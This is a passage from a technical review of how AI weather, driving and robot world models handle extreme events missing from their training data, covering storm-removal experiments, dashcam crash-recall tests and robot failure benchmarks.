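Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet, on one hazard, because training 25 versions of it took a lot of computing power. They expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness because they learn in much the same way, but they call this speculation. FourCastNet's design, AFNO, may however be unusually poor at extrapolating. The 2024 study *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* tested whether AI models could predict how a much warmer climate would change a severe storm from 2017. AFNO lost almost all of the effect of warming within 24 hours.

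FourCastNet is also deterministic, so it gives one forecast for each starting state instead of drawing from a range of possible futures. Such a model tends to predict something close to the average outcome, which smooths out extremes. This may partly explain why the models trained on all the data also made the storms too weak.

The team deleted entire global snapshots, including all the ordinary weather in them, but the random version shows that the loss of data alone did not cause the failure. The deletion left no tropical storms below 988 hPa, so the experiment does not show what would have happened if a filter had missed one storm in twenty.

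### Rain in Dubai

On 16 April 2024 a storm flooded the United Arab Emirates. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier) reports 144 mm of rain at Dubai Airport, about as much as normally falls there in a year and a half. In ERA5, which averages over larger areas, the region around the city received 60 mm in 12 hours. The most it had received in the training data of current AI models was 33 mm.

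Two of those models, GraphCast and AIFS, nevertheless predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted only about 25 mm. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) asked whether the successful models had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai or learned from equally strong storms of the same kind in other regions, which they call translocation. The training data contained many of these strong storms from elsewhere.

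To find out which, the team trained GraphCast further on altered data. They capped rainfall at 30 mm in 12 hours for storms of the same kind outside the Dubai area and left the Dubai data unchanged. The new forecast for Dubai dropped to just above 30 mm. The model still predicted the right winds and pressure patterns, and its average accuracy across 72 other dates hardly changed. GraphCast's original forecast had therefore relied on heavy rain elsewhere in its training data.

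This experiment resembles the driving pipelines that repair data instead of deleting it. Capping may do more harm than deletion because it trains the model on false values. The altered data contained many powerful storms with only 30 mm of rain, whereas deleting those storms would have left GraphCast with no evidence of how much rain they produce.

Models can understate extremes even when their training data includes similar events. Sun and colleagues also looked at five storms from 2020 to 2023 that each brought about 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast had trained on a storm of the same kind with 126 mm, yet its five-day forecasts for the five storms peaked at only 30 to 60 mm. They attribute this partly to the rarity of such storms and partly to neural networks learning broad patterns better than fine detail, which blurs sharp peaks. Likewise, a world model that underpredicts hard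 braking may do so despite having had enough examples of it.

### Record heat, cold and wind

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models, GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather, on weather that broke records after the models' training data ended. They found 162,751 heat records in 2020, counting each location and time separately. They compared the AI models with HRES, a physics-based model run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). The AI models mostly did better on weather as a whole, but HRES did better on record heat, cold and wind at almost every forecast length. The AI models also predicted too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if the forecasts had a soft limit near the most extreme value in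 the training data.

This looks like the FourCastNet result on a larger scale, but part of it may come from how the researchers chose the test cases. Suppose a perfect forecaster knows that tomorrow's temperature will be either 36 °C or 44 °C, with equal probability, and has to give a single number. The best answer on average is 40 °C, which will be four degrees too low if we later check only the days that reached 44 °C. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to the study by Zhang and colleagues, who had acknowledged the problem and added other tests to address it.

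The objection has much less force against the FourCastNet experiment. Sun and colleagues also chose storms that turned out to be extreme, but they tested every version of the model on the same storms. Choosing storms this way makes all the versions look too weak, so it cannot explain why those trained without strong storms did so much worse than the control.

Van Velthoven and colleagues then tested four probabilistic AI models on land records broken in 2022. These models generate many possible futures, as traffic simulators do, and so does IFS-ENS, the physics-based ECMWF system they were compared with. The AI models scored better than IFS-ENS on heat and cold at almost every forecast length, while the results for wind were mixed. For heat forecast two days ahead, their advantage grew from 18–34% at the old record to 55–62% at two standard deviations beyond it. *Probabilistic AI models outperform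 numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) also found that AI models forecast record heat better, in every region and at every forecast length.

These results are good evidence against the general claim that AI models cannot predict record weather. They are weaker evidence about the most extreme events, because only 28 readings in the 2022 data beat a heat record by two standard deviations. Much of the AI models' advantage on heat came from giving fewer false alarms. According to *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), physics-based models usually score better when researchers look only at extremes that happened, while AI models usually do when false alarms count for more than misses.

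Above all, a safety evaluator needs a system that predicts extreme events at the right frequency. None of the five systems that Van Velthoven and colleagues compared did so for those 28 extreme readings. IFS-ENS predicted such heat about eight times as often as it occurred, two AI models predicted it more than twice as often, and the other two predicted it about a third less often. A system can therefore beat its rival on a standard score and still give the wrong rate for the events that matter most.

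None of these studies removed extremes from the training data, which covered decades of global weather, including strong storms and heatwaves. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) points out that weather that breaks a record in one place may resemble weather from elsewhere in the training data. The models' success on local records is therefore compatible with FourCastNet's failure on storms stronger than any tropical storm in its training data.

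### Newer models on tropical cyclones

*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested newer probabilistic models on tropical cyclones. The best of them, Google DeepMind's FGN, predicted the path more accurately than IFS-ENS for about 90% of 41 storms from 2025. It also located the strongest winds more accurately, but it underestimated their speed, whereas IFS-ENS stayed within 10% of the reference value on average.

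FGN's storms were too weak but otherwise realistic. Lower pressure goes with stronger wind, with a rank correlation of −0.88 in the reference data and −0.83 in FGN's forecasts. The model had learned how pressure and wind vary together, but not how extreme they can become.

FGN had strong storms in its training data, so missing examples probably don't explain its weak winds. The quality of the examples may matter more. FGN trained first on ERA5, which understates the peak winds of tropical cyclones, and then on ECMWF's operational data, which shows stronger winds. The intensity of its storms still remained closer to ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues suggest that the ERA5 training may still influence the model, but they did not retrain it to test this. If they are right, a driving model trained first on smoothed recordings, such as those in the Waymo dataset, could simulate emergencies that are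 too mild, even after further training on sharper data.

FGN's success with storm tracks is also consistent with the removal experiment, in which FourCastNet predicted tracks well even without strong storms in its training data. Large-scale winds mostly determine where a cyclone goes, and those winds are not rare.

### A generator that went beyond its data

A second removal experiment had a more hopeful result. In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) built StormGen, a model that takes the first hours of a storm in southeast Texas and generates the rest of its rainfall. They withheld the 96 recorded storm sequences with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey, and trained the model on the others. It then generated 32 versions of each withheld storm. For a typical storm,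 about a third of the versions came within a factor of 1.25 of both its real duration and its real peak. This share did not systematically fall for more severe storms.

StormGen had an easier task than FourCastNet in one important respect. The researchers specified that it should produce an extreme storm, though not how long or intense the real one had been, whereas FourCastNet had to predict that a storm would become severe. The boundary for excluding storms from training also depended on duration and peak rainfall together, so long storms with moderate rain and short storms with violent rain could stay in the training data, and StormGen may have recombined them.

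StormGen also tends to make storms too wet. For the 24 hours after Harvey's landfall, its median estimate for two watersheds near Houston was 268 mm of rain, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. Tsao and colleagues say the generated storms suit stress tests, but that their frequency and size need calibration before anyone uses them to estimate probabilities. Likewise, a driving model that can generate a convincing crash on request may be a poor guide to how often crashes happen. Other researchers get extremes by steering simulations towards rare weather, as in *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025).

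### What carries over to driving and robots

The finding most likely to carry over is that average scores can hide the loss, especially in driving, where near-crashes are far rarer than strong storms were in FourCastNet's data. A developer would have to test the model on emergencies separately. It would be useful to start such a test in the middle of an emergency, because a driving model might predict that the danger will fade, as FourCastNet did with storms. For example, it might predict that a car already braking at 7 m/s² will soon ease off.

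The basin results suggest that a filter's scope matters. A fixed limit on braking deletes hard braking from every city's recordings, much as the 988 hPa rule deleted strong storms from every tropical ocean. A filter that affects only one city's recordings leaves similar emergencies elsewhere for the model to learn from, but they have to develop in a similar way. A driver on an empty test track may brake as hard as one who brakes for a child, but the recording doesn't show how a driver reacts to a child.

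The comparison works best for filters that cut off one end of a range, such as a limit on braking, because FourCastNet had to predict tropical pressures lower than any in its training data. It applies less well to crashes that a model could predict by combining patterns from ordinary driving. But weather has no equivalent of a driver who looks away, which could make road emergencies harder to learn than storms.

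Weather experiments also can't show the benefits of cleaning, because all the deleted storms were real, unlike most apparent collisions in traffic data. Real filters usually let some hazards through, so developers would learn more from an experiment that removed 50%, 90% and 99% of the strong storms. Using a probabilistic model would also help, since traffic simulators are usually probabilistic.

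A robot dataset that contains only successful attempts is more like the weather data missing the strongest storms everywhere than the data missing them in one ocean, because it lacks failures for every object and task. A dropped cup differs in kind from a successful grasp because it involves slipping, which successful attempts may hardly show, so more successes might help as little as storms outside the tropics helped FourCastNet. If developers kept the failures for some tasks, a model might apply what it learned from them to other tasks in which objects slip or tip for the same physical reasons.

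## Driving models tested on real crashes

Sun and colleagues started weather models shortly before real storms and checked whether the storms appeared in the forecasts. Driving models can be tested similarly, because dashboard cameras have filmed thousands of crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026), by a team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, uses 100 of these crashes, all involving the car that carried the camera.

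The team started each world model about 2.0, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5 seconds before the collision. The model received one video frame and the path the recording car actually took, but no information about how anyone else would move. It then generated 25 frames of video. Reviewers decided whether each video showed a collision, without knowing which model had made it. A model's collision recall is the share of real collisions that it also predicts in such a test.

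Two of the models, Vista and GEM, are video world models that learned mostly from routine driving. The third is the team's own "neutral world model", which also trained on crash videos. Recall rose as predictions started closer to the collision, but it stayed low throughout for Vista and GEM. Half a second before impact, when a car at 50 km/h has about seven metres left to travel, Vista predicted 9 of the 100 collisions, GEM 12 and the neutral model 86. The neutral model's lead over the other two is far too large to be chance. With impact so close, the difficulty of predicting the distant future cannot be the only reason Vista and GEM missed so many crashes.

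The neutral model's training data combined 7,700 clips from nuScenes with 7,939 from MM-AU, an archive of accident videos. Of the MM-AU clips, 6,194 show crashes and the rest show uneventful driving earlier in the same videos. The team repeated turning clips five times to balance the manoeuvres. Crash clips then made up 41% of the training samples. The team also changed the training loss so that errors in parts of the image showing other road users counted more.

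Ordinary driving datasets contain hardly any crashes, so the low recall of Vista and GEM is evidence about hazards that were never recorded. It is relevant to filtering only indirectly, because a filter that removed every crash from a dataset would leave the same gap.

### Four ways around a collision

The team sorted the crash-free rollouts from the half-second test by what happened instead of a crash. Most often, the recording car left the path the model had received, for example by slowing or stopping in time. The gap between the vehicles also often stopped closing, either because they moved at the same speed or because the scene froze or broke down. These two patterns account for nearly two-thirds of the 100 scenes for both Vista and GEM. In roughly another quarter, the other road user changed speed or direction, or faded out of the picture.

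In one recording, a van crosses the recording car's path just before a side collision. In Vista's prediction the van disappeared, and in GEM's the recording car stopped. In another recording, the recording car runs into the back of the car ahead. Vista predicted that the car ahead would keep pace, and GEM predicted that it would accelerate away. The neutral model predicted both collisions.

The team attributes these failures to survivorship bias. That explanation fits well where the other driver gets out of the way or the recording car brakes in time. It fits the vanishing van less well, since vans do not disappear in safe traffic either. The vanishing van and the scenes that freeze or break down look more like a general weakness of video models.

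Even the most common pattern has another possible explanation, which is that Vista and GEM can depart a long way from a requested path when no crash is coming. *ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely several models followed requests for the car to change lanes, speed up, slow down or stop, using 100 ordinary scenes from each of two datasets. In the Waymo scenes, GEM's car was on average 10.3 units (presumably metres) from the requested path, compared with 2.4 for NVIDIA's Cosmos3. In the nuPlan scenes, the average was 18.6 for Vista and 2.8 for Cosmos3.

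However, those paths were edited, while the crash test used paths that a car had really taken. Vista follows real paths much better. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) measured Vista's average error as 1.9 on human driving in Waymo scenes, though by a different method. Poor steering control probably explains some of the missed collisions and survivorship bias some of the others, but the Wisconsin results do not separate the two causes.

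### False collisions and missing near-crashes

A model that predicted a crash every time would have perfect recall, so the team also ran the models on 50 uneventful clips from MM-AU and 100 from nuScenes.

| | Vista | GEM | Neutral model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real collisions predicted, 0.5 seconds before impact | 9% | 12% | 86% |
| False collisions, uneventful MM-AU clips | 2% | 2% | 8% |
| False collisions, nuScenes clips | at most 1% | at most 1% | at most 1% |

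The MM-AU clips are the more useful control because they look like the crash footage. The neutral model predicted crashes in 8% of them, far fewer than if it had only learned that dashcam videos of this kind end in crashes. On standard measures of video quality in routine driving, it matched or beat Vista and GEM.

The size of the correction's downside is uncertain because the samples are small. The 8% is four clips out of 50, and the 2% is one clip. The neutral model's true rate on such footage could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 19%.

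All these rates are also very high for a safety evaluator that counts crashes. In the team's later tests, a rollout covers four seconds, so a false-collision rate of 1% means one imaginary crash in about seven minutes of driving. By comparison, the SHRP 2 study recorded very roughly one *near*-crash every few thousand miles. Vista can therefore greatly underpredict crashes in emergencies and still greatly overcount them in routine traffic.

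The more serious gap is that the uneventful clips are easy. The MM-AU clips come from the earliest part of each video, before anything has gone wrong. The study has no separate test on near-crashes, which look dangerous half a second before the closest approach but end safely. This matters because nearly every dangerous moment in an archive of accidents probably ends in a crash, which is the opposite fault to that of an ordinary driving log. The bias formula for filtering on outcomes also applies in reverse when a developer adds extra crashes.

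The 450 rear-end near-crashes and 27 crashes in the 100-Car study show how large the error could be. If a model could not distinguish the two from a single frame and predicted a collision in 86% of the 477 events, it would report about 410 crashes, 15 times the real number. Predicting a collision in 9% of them would give about 43, which is much closer. The neutral model can probably distinguish some crashes from near-crashes, since a crash is often unavoidable half a second before impact. But one frame does not show how fast the other vehicle is moving, so the model will sometimes have to guess.

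### Choosing between two paths

The team then used the models to choose actions. Two driving policies, ExploreVLA and AutoVLA, each proposed a path through the same scene, a world model generated a rollout for each path, and a scoring rule picked the better one:

R = S × (5·TTC + 5·P + 2·C) / 12

S is 1 unless the car comes within half a metre of another road user. If it does, S is t/8, where t is the time in seconds at which that happens. TTC rewards a longer time before the first close approach, and C rewards comfort. P depends on a separate rollout in which the car carries on as it was. If that rollout contains a close approach, P rewards slowing down, and otherwise it rewards progress. A world model that misses a danger in both rollouts therefore overstates S and TTC, and makes P reward progress instead of slowing down.

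The test used 200 NAVSIM scenes in which one policy's path scored above 0.9 on the benchmark and the other's below 0.2. Always choosing the better path would have given an average score of 0.959. Choosing with Vista gave 0.637, and with the neutral model 0.783. Since the worse paths scored between 0 and 0.2, Vista must have picked the better path in roughly 58% to 66% of the scenes and the neutral model in 77% to 82%, compared with 50% expected from random choice. Some of the remaining errors may come from the scoring rule, which, unlike NAVSIM's, has no term for leaving the road.

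The team also drove a research van towards a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart. In six trials on a controlled route, a person pulled the dummy across the van's path, sometimes from behind a parked car and sometimes in snow. At ten moments in each trial, five before the dummy set off and five after, the models had to choose whether to drive on or brake. A choice was correct if it matched what the human safety driver had done.

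Before the crossing, Vista chose correctly in all 30 frames and the neutral model in 27. The neutral model's three errors were all braking too early, in the last frame before the dummy moved. Once the dummy was crossing, the neutral model chose to brake in all 30 frames and Vista in only 9. In one of the 30 crossing frames, the neutral model's rollouts scored 0.06 for driving on and 0.98 for braking, while Vista's scored 0.75 and 0.59. Vista had kept the dummy at a roughly constant distance from the van, as it had done with the car ahead in the rear-end crash.

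This is the best evidence in the study that optimism can lead to a dangerous decision, but the test was small. The 60 frames come from only six crossings, and the van was approaching at about 2 to 4 m/s. Every trial contained a crossing, so the test doesn't show whether the neutral model also brakes when the dummy stops safely at the kerb. The model also took about 23 seconds to generate each rollout, so for now it can choose between paths only in recorded scenes.

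### What else differed from Vista and GEM

The neutral model differed from the other two in more than its training on crash footage. It also used the new loss, and its training videos came from the same archive as the test crashes. The videos themselves were different, but the model had already trained on similar cameras, picture quality and paths, which the team had to estimate from the video. Each model also ran with its own generation settings.

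In the only training ablation, the researchers removed the new loss to measure its effect on how closely generated road users follow a prescribed path. The loss helped, especially with pedestrians. The researchers do not report collision recall for a version trained without the crash clips, in either the main text or the supplement.

Training that version would take fairly little computing, since the original took about 1,500 hours on A100 graphics processors. The team could keep the nuScenes clips and the uneventful MM-AU clips, drop the 6,194 crash clips, and repeat the remaining ones to keep the amount of training equal. Both versions would be trained on footage from the same cameras with the same loss, so a large drop in recall would suggest that removing the crash footage caused it.

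The paths may also have revealed the crashes. The neutral model receives the recording car's position at frames 5, 10, 15 and 20 of each rollout. Timing details in the supplement imply that frames are about a sixth of a second apart. If so, all four positions in the half-second test come from after the collision. A path that stops abruptly or jerks to one side suggests that the car hit something, and the neutral model had trained on crash videos with such paths. Vista and GEM received the same paths but had trained on few crashes, so they had little chance to learn what such paths meant.

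The hint cannot explain everything, because the neutral model still predicted danger in the dummy trials, where the path for driving on was hypothetical and contained no trace of a collision. The NAVSIM paths were also only proposals. Crash footage probably explains much of the neutral model's success, but the jump from 9% to 86% does not measure the footage's effect.

### Unsafe driving from a simulator

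Yang and colleagues compared the same model with and without extra data. They trained ReSim on 4 million clips from online driving videos, 85,000 clips from NAVSIM, and 88,000 clips from CARLA, a driving simulator. In about half of the CARLA clips, a competent program drove for one second, then another took over for four. The second program turned at random, forced its way into another lane, or switched off the brakes and accelerated into the vehicle ahead.

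One test, in 540 Waymo scenes, compared the path in the generated video with the human path given to the model. Another used the models to choose between two policies in 300 NAVSIM scenes where one policy failed and the other succeeded.

| | Path error (lower is better) | NAVSIM score after choosing (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Vista | 1.89 | 59.2 |
| ReSim without CARLA data | 1.18 | 69.7 |
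| ReSim with CARLA data | 0.86 | 74.1 |
| Real video, or a perfect chooser | 0.58 | 94.2 |

The CARLA data helped on both tests, even though it made up only about 2% of the clips. But ReSim achieved about 70% of its improvement over Vista without that data, so this part must come from other differences, such as its larger pretrained video generator, its training method and its way of scoring the rollouts. If Yang and colleagues had compared only the finished model with Vista, a reader might have credited the whole gain to the unsafe driving. The Wisconsin study makes only that kind of comparison. The share due to the CARLA data could be very different for collision recall, which the ReSim tests do not measure.

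The ablation does not isolate the effect of hazards either, because removing the CARLA data also removes about 44,000 clips of competent driving with exactly known paths, and those alone might teach a model to follow a path more closely. A better control would have kept the competent half. As in the Wisconsin study, the unsafe driving was missing from the real recordings because hardly anyone had driven that way, not because a filter had removed it.

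During training on NAVSIM clips, the researchers hid the car's future path half the time, so that the model also learned what drivers usually do. For CARLA clips, they always supplied the path, so the model could learn what follows from a reckless swerve without learning that drivers often swerve recklessly. This removes one reason for deleting bad driving from a dataset, but only when the recording car makes the mistake. When another driver runs a red light, the model isn't given that driver's path in advance.

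### Crashes along a prescribed path

The neutral model can also receive the future positions of other road users, as a series of boxes drawn on the picture. The Wisconsin team took 158 nuScenes scenes and used STRIVE, an existing method for generating accident-prone traffic, to design a path that brings a vehicle or pedestrian into conflict with the car. The model followed these paths closely. For every metre a path moved a road user sideways from its recorded position, vehicles in the generated video moved about 0.96 metres and pedestrians moved 0.84.

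A model that is given the other car's path only has to draw the crash. Without the path, it must also predict that the other driver will fail to stop, and only this second ability is relevant to whether a world model underestimates danger. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* that when a crash generator receives boxes for every moment of a scene, the boxes already fix the physics of the collision and the model only fills in its appearance.

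Prescribed paths are still useful for stress tests because engineers can check how a policy handles a car that cuts in at a chosen moment. But the frequency of such events depends on the source of the paths. If the paths come from a traffic model trained on filtered recordings, the filter still affects how often these events occur. STRIVE is an example, because its training data went through the filter described earlier for vehicles on non-drivable ground.

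### Other tests of crash data

No published driving study seems to have trained the same video world model with and without real crash footage while keeping everything else the same, though a few come close.

Chen and colleagues trained a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos further on simulated and real collisions. They measured how much the total momentum of two vehicles changed at impact, as a fraction of their momentum beforehand. In a real crash, it should hardly change. The average change fell from 0.89 to 0.65 after the training. Real and simulator videos scored 0.31, rather than close to 0, because the method of measuring speeds from video is imprecise. Any generated video without a collision received the maximum penalty of 1. Some of the improvement may therefore come from more videos containing a collision, which would be good evidence for the value of crash data, but the paper does not report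 how many did. The further training also rewarded the model for obeying the laws of physics, so the crash data was not the only change.

*Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of crash data, although its system retrieves records of real crashes while generating a scenario and is not a video world model. Emergency responses made up 32% of behaviour in real crashes, 22% of the behaviour generated with the records, and 12% without them. Unlike Vista and GEM, which were too optimistic, the system still produced crashes without the records, but with too few emergency responses. Stoler and colleagues noted a similar gap in large driving datasets. Missing crash data can therefore make simulated crashes too severe as well as too rare.

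Some results suggest that a model may not need to see crashes to produce them. *BirdDreams* (2026) shows two rollouts from the same starting scene in which the surrounding vehicles move differently, and only one ends in a collision. *CounterScene* (2026) takes a scene that ended safely and steers one road user towards the place where its path crosses the car's, removing the delay that had kept them apart. A learned traffic model then generates a realistic path for that road user and everyone else's responses, and the scene becomes dangerous without a prescribed crash path. Some models may therefore be able to produce collisions even when collisions are much too rare in their ordinary rollouts. The Wisconsin team generated only one rollout per scene, so its results do not show whether Vista would have predicted more of the collisions in 100 attempts. Neither *BirdDreams* nor *CounterScene*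 measures how often a model predicts a crash that really happened.

Standard tests can also favour models that predict too few crashes. When Wang and colleagues had models simulate unplanned lane changes and stops, they counted fewer apparent collisions as better. Their own model had the lowest rate in the Waymo scenes, at 0.26% of generated frames, compared with 0.47% for Cosmos3 and 0.87% for GEM. Many generated collisions are surely errors, and people who compared the videos strongly preferred the new model's traffic. But some of those lane changes might have caused a crash in reality, and nobody knows which. The new model learned how drivers respond from recorded traffic, where other drivers mostly had time to react, and it predicts only one response to each manoeuvre. Its low collision rate could come partly from having other drivers yield too readily.

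*How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) disputes the claim that Vista can predict what would have happened if a driver had acted differently, because the model receives only the moments before the action and not how the episode unfolded. The paper uses the CARLA simulator to run the same episode twice with different actions, which shows exactly what follows from each. Near-crashes simulated this way could test whether a model predicts a collision when a driver brakes half a second late and a safe outcome when the same driver brakes in time.

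Other developers fill the gap with generated video. *RISE* (2026) takes scenes from NAVSIM and nuScenes and uses a general video model, Wan 2.7, to add an incident to each. This produces pairs of clips with the same beginning, one safe and one dangerous, which ordinary logs lack. But the incidents are only as realistic as the video model can make them, and their frequency depends on the developers' choices.

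### Filtered crash footage

Developers also filter crash videos, so collecting them does not remove the problem. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* started with 8,815 training videos from MM-AU and obtained crash clips from 6,194 of them. It dropped the other 30% because they had failed an earlier project's quality checks, were too short or lacked the necessary annotations. It selected the test crashes in the same way.

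These requirements are sensible, since a model can learn little from a video in which nothing is visible, but they may remove the most violent crashes more often than mild ones. Chen and colleagues report that tracking software often fails on crash footage because of blur, sudden changes of view and vehicles that block one another. If the excluded crashes are more violent, the neutral model's recall on crashes in general may be lower than 86%. The original archive is public, so researchers could label the collisions in the excluded videos by hand and run the same test on them.

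## Robot models tested on actions that should fail

Researchers can put a cup back in the same place and have a robot try again, whereas a crash video can't show what would have happened if the driver had braked half a second earlier. They can therefore start a world model twice from the same picture, once with an action that succeeds and once with an action that fails, and check whether the two predictions differ. Because the scene, camera and lighting stay the same, any difference must come from the action or from chance. Researchers can also carry out the altered action in a physics simulator or on a real arm to find the correct outcome.

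### Optimism bias in 12 models

Optimism bias is a world model's tendency to predict success or safety for actions that in fact lead to failure or harm. In May 2026, Yang and colleagues turned this into a number in their benchmark MiraBench. They take an action that completes a task, such as placing a cup on a plate, and alter it so that it should fail. Let Y be 1 if the model's rollout shows the task completed and 0 if it does not. Then

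OB = E[ Y(rollout) | the real outcome is failure ]

where the average runs over starting scenes, tasks, and types and severities of alteration. A model that always predicts the failure scores 0, and one that always predicts success scores 1. By the same logic, Vista's collision recall of 9% half a second before impact is an optimism bias of 91%.

The six alterations copy common mistakes. In four of them, the gripper closes too weakly, opens too early, lets the object slip on the way, or shakes while touching it. In the other two, the wrist tilts or the arm reaches too far. Some models receive these mistakes as motor commands, while models that accept only text receive a written description. An AI model that interprets images then judges the last part of each rollout. On test samples, the benchmark's automatic judges agreed with human experts more than 85% of the time.

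| Model (billions of parameters) | Input | Normal tasks completed | Optimism bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo (2) | Motor commands | 14% | 51% |
| DreamDojo (14) | Motor commands | 18% | 87% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 (2) | Motor commands | 92% | 77% |
| DreamDojo-GR1 (14) | Motor commands | 92% | 87% |
| Cosmos-GR1 (2) | Motor commands | 68% | 83% |
| Cosmos-GR1 (14) | Motor commands | 54% | 85% |
| Cosmos-GR1 (14) | Text | 76% | 69% |
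| Wan 2.1 (14) | Text | 58% | 13% |
| Wan 2.2 (5) | Text | 92% | 44% |
| Happy Horse | Text | 96% | 44% |
| WanX | Text | 70% | 54% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | Text | 100% | 64% |

The text models mostly appear to do better, but their test was easier, because a sentence about a gripper letting go too early almost describes the video the model should generate. Wan 2.1's low score is not good evidence that it can predict failure either. Yang and colleagues point out that a model with poor video quality seldom produces a recognisable success, and Wan 2.1 completed only 58% of the tasks even with correct instructions.

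The larger DreamDojo model completed 18% of the tasks with correct actions, yet counted as optimistic for 87% of the actions that should fail. It is unlikely to have shown far more successes with wrong actions than with right ones, so the judge probably also counts a rollout as optimistic when it hardly differs from the normal one. If so, the score partly measures whether the model ignores the action. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests only about 39 test cases per model, so a gap of a few points means little.

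Some of the actions that MiraBench expects to fail might also succeed. Yang and colleagues rely on basic physics to say that an altered action will fail. Xu and colleagues later tested the same six kinds of alteration in a simulator, with a different robot and their own severity scale, and only 484 of 1,680 attempts failed. Even at the highest severity, only 158 of 336 failed. If some of MiraBench's alterations were equally mild, the benchmark counted some correct predictions of success as optimism.

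MiraBench also compares models before and after further training on recordings of a humanoid robot, most of them successful. The further-trained models have "GR1" in their names. In the smaller DreamDojo, this training raised task completion from 14% to 92% and optimism from 51% to 77%. In the larger one, optimism stayed at 87%. The smaller model's optimism may have risen partly because it had learned to show a completed task at all. The comparison is relevant to filtering because removing failures from a dataset also leaves only successes, but here the developers added data and removed none.

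### Policies that act inside the model

MiraBench fixes the action in advance, but in a safety evaluator the policy reacts to each predicted scene, so one wrong prediction can change all its later actions. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven world models with policies that react in this way. Its largest test uses RoboTwin, a physics simulator for two-armed robots. Five policies attempted 20 tasks, 50 times each, in the simulator and again inside each world model from matching starting scenes.

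The team separated planning failures, in which the policy targets the wrong object or performs steps in the wrong order, from execution failures, in which it attempts the right action but drops or misses the object. For each policy and task, they calculated the share of all attempts that ended in each type of failure, then averaged the absolute differences between the simulator's shares and the world model's. This average error ranged from 15.9 percentage points for the best model to 33.5 for the worst. Two runs of the simulator differed by 6.1 points on the same measure, so chance explains only a small part of the error.

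Some of these errors overstate failure. In one task, a policy called FastWAM has to arrange blocks by size. In the simulator it failed in 88% of attempts, including 66% while grasping the small block and 16% while putting a block down. In DreamDojo, 6% of attempts failed at the grasp and 46% at the placement. Adding up the stages gives total failure rates of 76% to 100% for the seven models, four of which exceeded the simulator's rate. An engineer who looked only at the total might have trusted DreamDojo and then worked on the wrong part of the policy.

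The last test covers small scene changes that make a policy fail. In one example, a policy that had to set a bottle upright succeeded every time with the bottle turned to −60° and never at −80°. Four of the seven world models predicted a higher success rate at −80° than at −60°, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points.

Zhang and colleagues collected 60 such pairs of scenes by looking for neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 points. They tested seven models on each pair, and the model understated the size of the change in 400 of the 420 comparisons (95.2%). The team then estimated the simulator's success rates again with new random seeds, and a further repeat of the simulator runs reproduced the changes to within two points on average. This makes it less likely that the result was exaggerated by choosing pairs with large differences,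 some of which might have been luck.

A model can understate a change without being optimistic, since a model in which the policy fails under every condition also shows no change. Understatement is still a serious fault in a safety evaluator, because engineers need the evaluator to find the conditions under which a policy fails. The benchmark tests finished models and does not vary their training data, so it gives no direct evidence on whether a lack of failures in that data caused these errors.

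### Leaving failures out of training

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *World-VLA-Loop*, did vary the training data. They had found that NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict 2 often shows a successful grasp when the gripper is slightly off target. They trained it further on 35,000 simulated attempts, including many failures, and then adapted it to each new task with roughly 50 successes and 50 failures. Most of the failures were near-successes, in which a small error lets the object slip away. The team then repeated the adaptation without the near-successes.

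The table gives the share of test attempts for which the predicted video showed the right outcome, whether success or failure.

| Training | Simulated task 1 | Simulated task 2 | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| With near-successes | 92% | 90% | 90% |
| Without near-successes | 60% | 66% | 54% |
| With near-successes, but without learning to predict a success label | 68% | 70% | 80% |

If about half of the test attempts were failures, a model that always predicted success would be right about half the time. The paper does not give the proportion of failures, but 54% to 66% is close enough to half to suggest that the model without near-successes missed most of them.

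This is the most direct evidence here about filtering. The deleted attempts were real, and developers who keep only successful demonstrations, as is usual, would delete the same kind of data. The comparison changes only the adaptation stage, so the model had presumably already learned from simulated failures in other tasks. If so, that earlier training did not make up for the deleted attempts.

The size of the effect is less certain. Leaving out the failures also removes about half of the adaptation data, and Liu and colleagues do not say whether they replaced it with extra successes. Their model also learns to label each moment as successful or not, and those labels carry much less information when every attempt succeeds. The third row shows that the labels matter. In the simulated tasks, the failures helped mainly when combined with the labels, but on the real robot they seem to have helped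 a good deal without them.

Their robot experiment also showed how a policy can exploit a gap in a world model. After a first round of training inside the model, a policy that was supposed to push a cube learned to move in front of it, because the model had not learned that this fails. The team recorded the new mistakes on the real robot and added them to the training data. The policy succeeded in 27% of real attempts at the start, 40% after the first round, and 53% after the second.

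### Adding failures to a released model

Xu and colleagues asked in October 2026 whether developers can repair a model after training. They used Cosmos Policy, which predicts future images and a score, called a value, that should be high when the robot is about to succeed. Their main tests used LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks.

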